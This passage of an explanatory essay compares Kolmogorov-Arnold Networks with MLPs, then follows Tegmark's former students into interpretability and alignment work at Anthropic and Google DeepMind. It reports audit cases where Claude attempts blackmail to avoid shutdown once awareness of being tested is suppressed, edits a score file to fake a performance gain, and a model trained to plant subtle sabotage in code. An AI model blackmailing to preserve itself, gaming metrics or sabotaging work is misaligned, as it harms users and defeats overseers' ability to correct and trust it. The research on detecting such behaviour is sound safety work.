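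On handwritten digits, MLPs were more accurate than KANs at every size tested. With up to 5,000 parameters, MLPs reached 87.5 per cent accuracy and KANs 54.8 per cent. With up to 500,000, MLPs reached 98.6 per cent and KANs 97.3 per cent. These KANs lacked the base function that Liu and colleagues add to each curve, so the standard design might do slightly better.

### How far one can read a KAN

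Later papers often call KANs interpretable because a curve is easier to look at than a matrix of weights. *LabelKAN* (2026), which applies KANs to bird communities, calls them interpretable partly because they are smaller and partly because their curves can be plotted. But *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that as a KAN grows, it becomes harder to follow how the curves combine, even if each one is simple. It suggests that a KAN may be readable only while it is fairly small.

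Even a small KAN can be hard to interpret. In relativity, two velocities *u* and *v*, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*). Liu and colleagues first worked out a KAN with five layers for this formula, but training and pruning produced one with two. They connect this to a trick that physicists know: convert each velocity to a "rapidity", add the rapidities and convert back,

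(*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*) = tanh(artanh *u* + artanh *v*).

Combining half the speed of light with itself gives 0.8 times the speed of light either way. However, this method needs only one hidden node and the trained KAN had two, so the KAN may have found something else. The researchers warn that very compact networks can be harder to interpret because they pack information more tightly than people find comfortable.

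Networks can also compute the same function in different ways. To multiply *x* and *y*, the network in the original paper used ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x*² + *y*²))/2, whereas the one in *KAN 2.0* used ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4. Both formulas equal *xy*, so the choice doesn't affect predictions, but a scientist who wants to know how nature produces the output cannot tell from one trained network which decomposition is meaningful. Training several networks from different starting points would at least reveal the alternatives.

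The examples of discovery so far are also weak evidence that KANs can help with problems whose answers are unknown. In the physics and knot examples, the researchers knew the target formula while they chose functions and network shapes. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that prior knowledge skewed the process in its elasticity example, and presents the software mainly as a convenient way to test guesses. A stronger test would give scientists data from a law they do not know, have some use KANs and others use symbolic regression or plots from an MLP, and compare how often each group finds the law.

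Liu and colleagues advise using MLPs when training speed matters, and trying KANs for accuracy or interpretability, "at least for small-scale AI + Science problems". Much of the criticism based on images, sound and text therefore does not apply to their advice. But they also wrote that KANs should be comparable to or better than MLPs except in speed, and the later comparisons do not support such a broad claim. *KAN 2.0* says more cautiously that KANs need further development before they can surpass the best existing models.

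### Where researchers use KANs in 2026

KANs are used mostly in science and engineering. The review *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) lists work on discovering physical laws, solving differential equations and learning operators, which map one function to another. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) extends the research on trapped electrons to systems of many interacting particles. Outside physics, researchers have tried KANs on bird communities and, in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks* (2026), on pricing bonds that insure against catastrophes.

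Even for differential equations, KANs are not a clear replacement for MLPs. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that KANs were more accurate than MLPs and converged faster on a range of problems involving solid materials. Ni and colleagues cite Shukla and colleagues, who found the original spline KANs less accurate and less efficient than MLPs on the problems they tested. The choice of equation, spline and training settings seems to matter as much as the choice between KANs and MLPs.

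For images, audio and text, the comparisons give little reason to replace MLPs. Liu and colleagues suggested putting KANs into transformers, but also asked whether a task such as language modelling has a smooth Kolmogorov-Arnold representation, and whether training would find it. Their results on formulas don't resolve either question, because a formula consists of the sums and simple curves that a KAN is designed to learn.

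## The group's alumni in interpretability and alignment teams

Seven researchers wrote most of these papers with Tegmark, and four of them have gone to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Of these four, Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni were Tegmark's students, while Samuel Marks and Wes Gurnee worked with him but learned much of the subject elsewhere.

### Students and collaborators

Engels did his PhD research in the group and is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to MATS's profile *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. MATS is a programme in which trainee AI safety researchers work under experienced mentors. In April 2025, Kantamneni was Tegmark's master's student and Berkeley had just accepted him for a PhD, according to SCAI's *Subhash KANTAMNENI* (2025). By July 2026 he was at Anthropic. Liang's (2026) slides on a paper from the company list him as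 an author.

Ziming Liu finished his physics PhD under Tegmark in 2025 and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University's College of AI, according to the university's page *Ziming LIU*. Eric Michaud finished his physics PhD under Tegmark the same year. His CV also lists a summer at the interpretability company Goodfire, where he studied how curved features affect sparse autoencoders. David Baek began a PhD with Tegmark in September 2023, according to his CV. Neither Michaud's nor Baek's home page lists a later employer.

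Gurnee joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23, where Neel Nanda supervised his work on separating concepts that share the same dimensions. He then finished his PhD at MIT, working with Bertsimas and Tegmark among others, and joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's page *Wes Gurnee*. Marks trained as a number theorist and attended MATS in the summer of 2022, according to MATS's page *Sam Marks*. His own page says he received his PhD from Harvard in May 2023 and then became a postdoc under David Bau at Northeastern. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team.

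### From a truth direction to hidden behaviour

Marks's team wants to judge an AI system by whether the processes behind its behaviour look suspicious, rather than by whether the behaviour itself looks good. One problem it works on, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, is detecting when a language model is lying, even if this is hard to tell from its inputs and outputs. The practical hope behind the truth probes was the same. Besides reading activations, the team looks for good ways to question models.

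The methods in Marks's papers have changed considerably. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to explain activations, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains them to report behaviours they have learned. Neither approach requires truth, or any other property, to lie along one direction. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

This makes success depend on whether a technique leads an auditor to the hidden behaviour, which researchers can check when they have planted the behaviour themselves. Suppose a model answers every geography question truthfully but plants faults in the code it writes. A truth probe could classify all its statements about cities correctly, and an auditor who relied on the probe would still miss the faults.

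### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kantamneni, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for audits of this kind. It measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says, so unlike a linear probe, it needs no labelled examples.

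Let **h**_ℓ,ₜ be the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*. The researchers compute the matrix

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,ₜ′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,ₜ

over a thousand texts, all tokens *t*, and all tokens *t*′ from *t* onwards. Each entry gives the average change in one coordinate of the final activation per unit change in one coordinate at layer ℓ. To read an activation **h**, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ, rescale the result and apply the model's own output matrix *W*, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary:

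scores = *W* · norm(*J*_ℓ **h**).

The top-ranked tokens are the words that this activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to use a word from the activation's effect in one sentence. Each vocabulary token also has its own direction at each layer, a row of the matrix *WJ*_ℓ.

These directions let researchers edit an activation precisely. Suppose the direction for *soccer* is (1, 0, 0), the direction for *rugby* is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). Swapping the amounts of soccer and rugby gives (1, 5, 7) and leaves everything else unchanged. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, its answer was "Soccer" before the swap and "Rugby" after it.

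That could just mean the edit made the word *rugby* more likely. A better example in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing *spider* with *ant* inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Making the word *ant* more likely would not alone have produced 6, so a later step must have used the edited concept.

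The researchers also split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. One, built from 16 J-lens directions, held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the other part, rescaled to the same size. Some advantage was inevitable, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. The result is still a reason for caution about plots of leading principal components, which the group used for truth and for number circles, because the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that control the model's answers.

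A model can also represent a single fact separately for different uses. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's representation of *Spanish* with *French* while it read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So if an edit fails to change one kind of answer, the model may still use the edited representation for other kinds.

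With the J-lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues treat concepts as directions in the residual stream and test them by intervention, as in the earlier work. Unlike that work, they don't use labelled datasets or search for simple shapes. As with sparse autoencoders, they describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, but each J-lens direction comes with its own word, so nobody has to guess a description. They present the lens as a refinement of the logit lens, an older tool that applies the output matrix directly to intermediate activations. The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience, mainly from Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux's model, as Anthropic's *External commentary* on the paper acknowledges. Gurnee's earlier study of how Claude counts characters is closer to the MIT work, because it traces a curved representation that the model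 computes with.

### The lens in an audit

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read the emails about the affair, the J-lens showed the word *leverage* and the beginning of the word *blackmail*. It also showed *fake* and *fictional* early in the prompt.

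To test whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as *fake*, *mock* and *simulation*, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. After the edit, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 edited runs and in none of 180 unedited ones. If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

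Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but removing the directions may have damaged the model's reasoning. The right comparison would be to remove 28 equally active directions with unrelated meanings. In most of the edited runs, the model still refused to blackmail, often on the grounds that it is wrong. The researchers conclude only that awareness of the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour.

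Other examples come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. While it typed the false figures, the lens showed the word *manipulation*. Anthropic suggests that words like this probably reflect the model's intent. They could equally describe the text, since the model was writing manipulated figures. Anyone reading the log could also see the edit without the lens.

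A model that Anthropic had trained to write subtly sabotaged code is a harder case. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked unremarkable, the lens showed *fake*, *secretly*, *deliberately* and *fraud* at the start of the model's response. No such words appeared for an unmodified model. This is close to what an auditor needs, but the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't would also need to know how often such words appear in harmless models over thousands of ordinary requests.

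Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that a model might misbehave in well-practised ways without using these representations. Outsiders cannot repeat the edits on Claude because its weights are private. However, Anthropic has released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Why the questions changed

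The alumni moved from toy models to commercial ones partly because they gained access to them. At MIT, Gurnee studied Llama-2 because anyone could download its weights, whereas editing Claude's activations requires access to weights that are not public. For a company about to release a model, whether it will deceive its users is also a more urgent question than whether it represents numbers as a helix.

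The change had begun at MIT, where Kantamneni's thesis included, besides his work on addition and his tests of sparse autoencoders, a study of scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. He, Engels, Baek and Tegmark presented the study at a conference in 2025 as *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They used four games (Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames) to measure how success at oversight depends on the systems' general ability. They also worked out how best to arrange a chain of overseers, each supervising a stronger system. They were still looking for regular scaling, but none of the games requires looking inside a network.

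The change also happened outside Tegmark's group. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has grown more pessimistic about ambitious versions of the field since mid-2024. He now does less basic science and more work on practical problems such as monitoring. Tegmark's former students would have met the same change in Nanda's team whatever they had learned at MIT.

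### Liu's case for toy models

In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) compares AI research to astronomy before Newton. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Kepler found regularities in the records, and Newton explained them. Liu thinks AI research is still mostly at Tycho's stage, and that even its observations are primitive because most researchers track only a few performance measures.

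He wants researchers to collect many more phenomena like grokking before they build theories. He says they should use toy models that ideally run in one notebook on an ordinary processor, and describe each from as many angles as possible, even if the results are not useful or don't form a complete story. He blames academic publishing for the lack of such work. Conferences reward better performance or a compelling story, he argues, so researchers abandon a toy model once it has given the result they wanted. He admits to discarding observations that fascinated him because he could not turn them into a paper. He now publishes partial results on a blog and planned to use them in a course at Tsinghua.

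Liu (2026) writes in *Physics of AI – How to Begin* that he aims to build shared, objective knowledge before anyone makes subjective claims. His programme relaxes the demand that every study end in a theory and continues the approach of his MIT thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science* (2025), which uses deliberately oversimplified models and treats grokking as a phase that researchers can control and eliminate.

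Experiments that need little compute would make it easier to check whether a result depends on one network design or choice of settings, as several results on grokking do. They can't show whether the result holds in a large language model, and Liu's advice to stay with a toy model until it is fully understood delays that test. He acknowledges that the approach doesn't suit every problem. In *When should I use physics of AI?*, he warns that a methodology becomes a doctrine once it is the only acceptable way to solve problems.

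### What the hiring is evidence of

Engels's career best supports the view that the group trained people in methods the laboratories needed. At MIT he helped compare sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes under difficult conditions. Conmy's publication list names Engels as second author of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), written with Nanda and five others, about probes for Google's language models. The months he had spent looking for baselines that beat a promising probe would have made him an obvious person to ask for help with that work.

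But probes are older than Tegmark's group, and Marks and Gurnee both went through MATS before they wrote their papers with him. Marks's doctorate was in pure mathematics. Anthropic may have wanted able researchers who could learn quickly, whichever methods they already knew. Only two of Tegmark's five students are known to have joined either company, which is too few to distinguish the two explanations. It would help to compare them with interpretability students of similar ability from other universities. If the laboratories hired those students just as often and gave them the same work, training in Tegmark's group would explain little.

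Papers by lab researchers who never worked with Tegmark would be better evidence of the group's influence. These researchers might, for example, monitor a model using the difference between its average activations on true and false statements, or check for circular features before editing a concept. Their papers would be stronger evidence if they chose these methods after comparing them with simpler ones.

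Even clear influence would not show whether the original claims are true. A laboratory could hire Kantamneni for showing that a popular tool did not beat simple probes, without caring whether GPT-J uses the "Clock" algorithm to add. To test the claims, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on newer models, add the missing controls, and publish any failures too.

An audit could provide part of the test for the truth direction. One team of auditors would receive a truth probe, another could only question the model, and neither would know what the model was hiding. The team with the probe would have to find more of the model's lies than the other team. That would be hard, since truth probes did little better than a plain question in Anthropic's 2025 tests on lying models.
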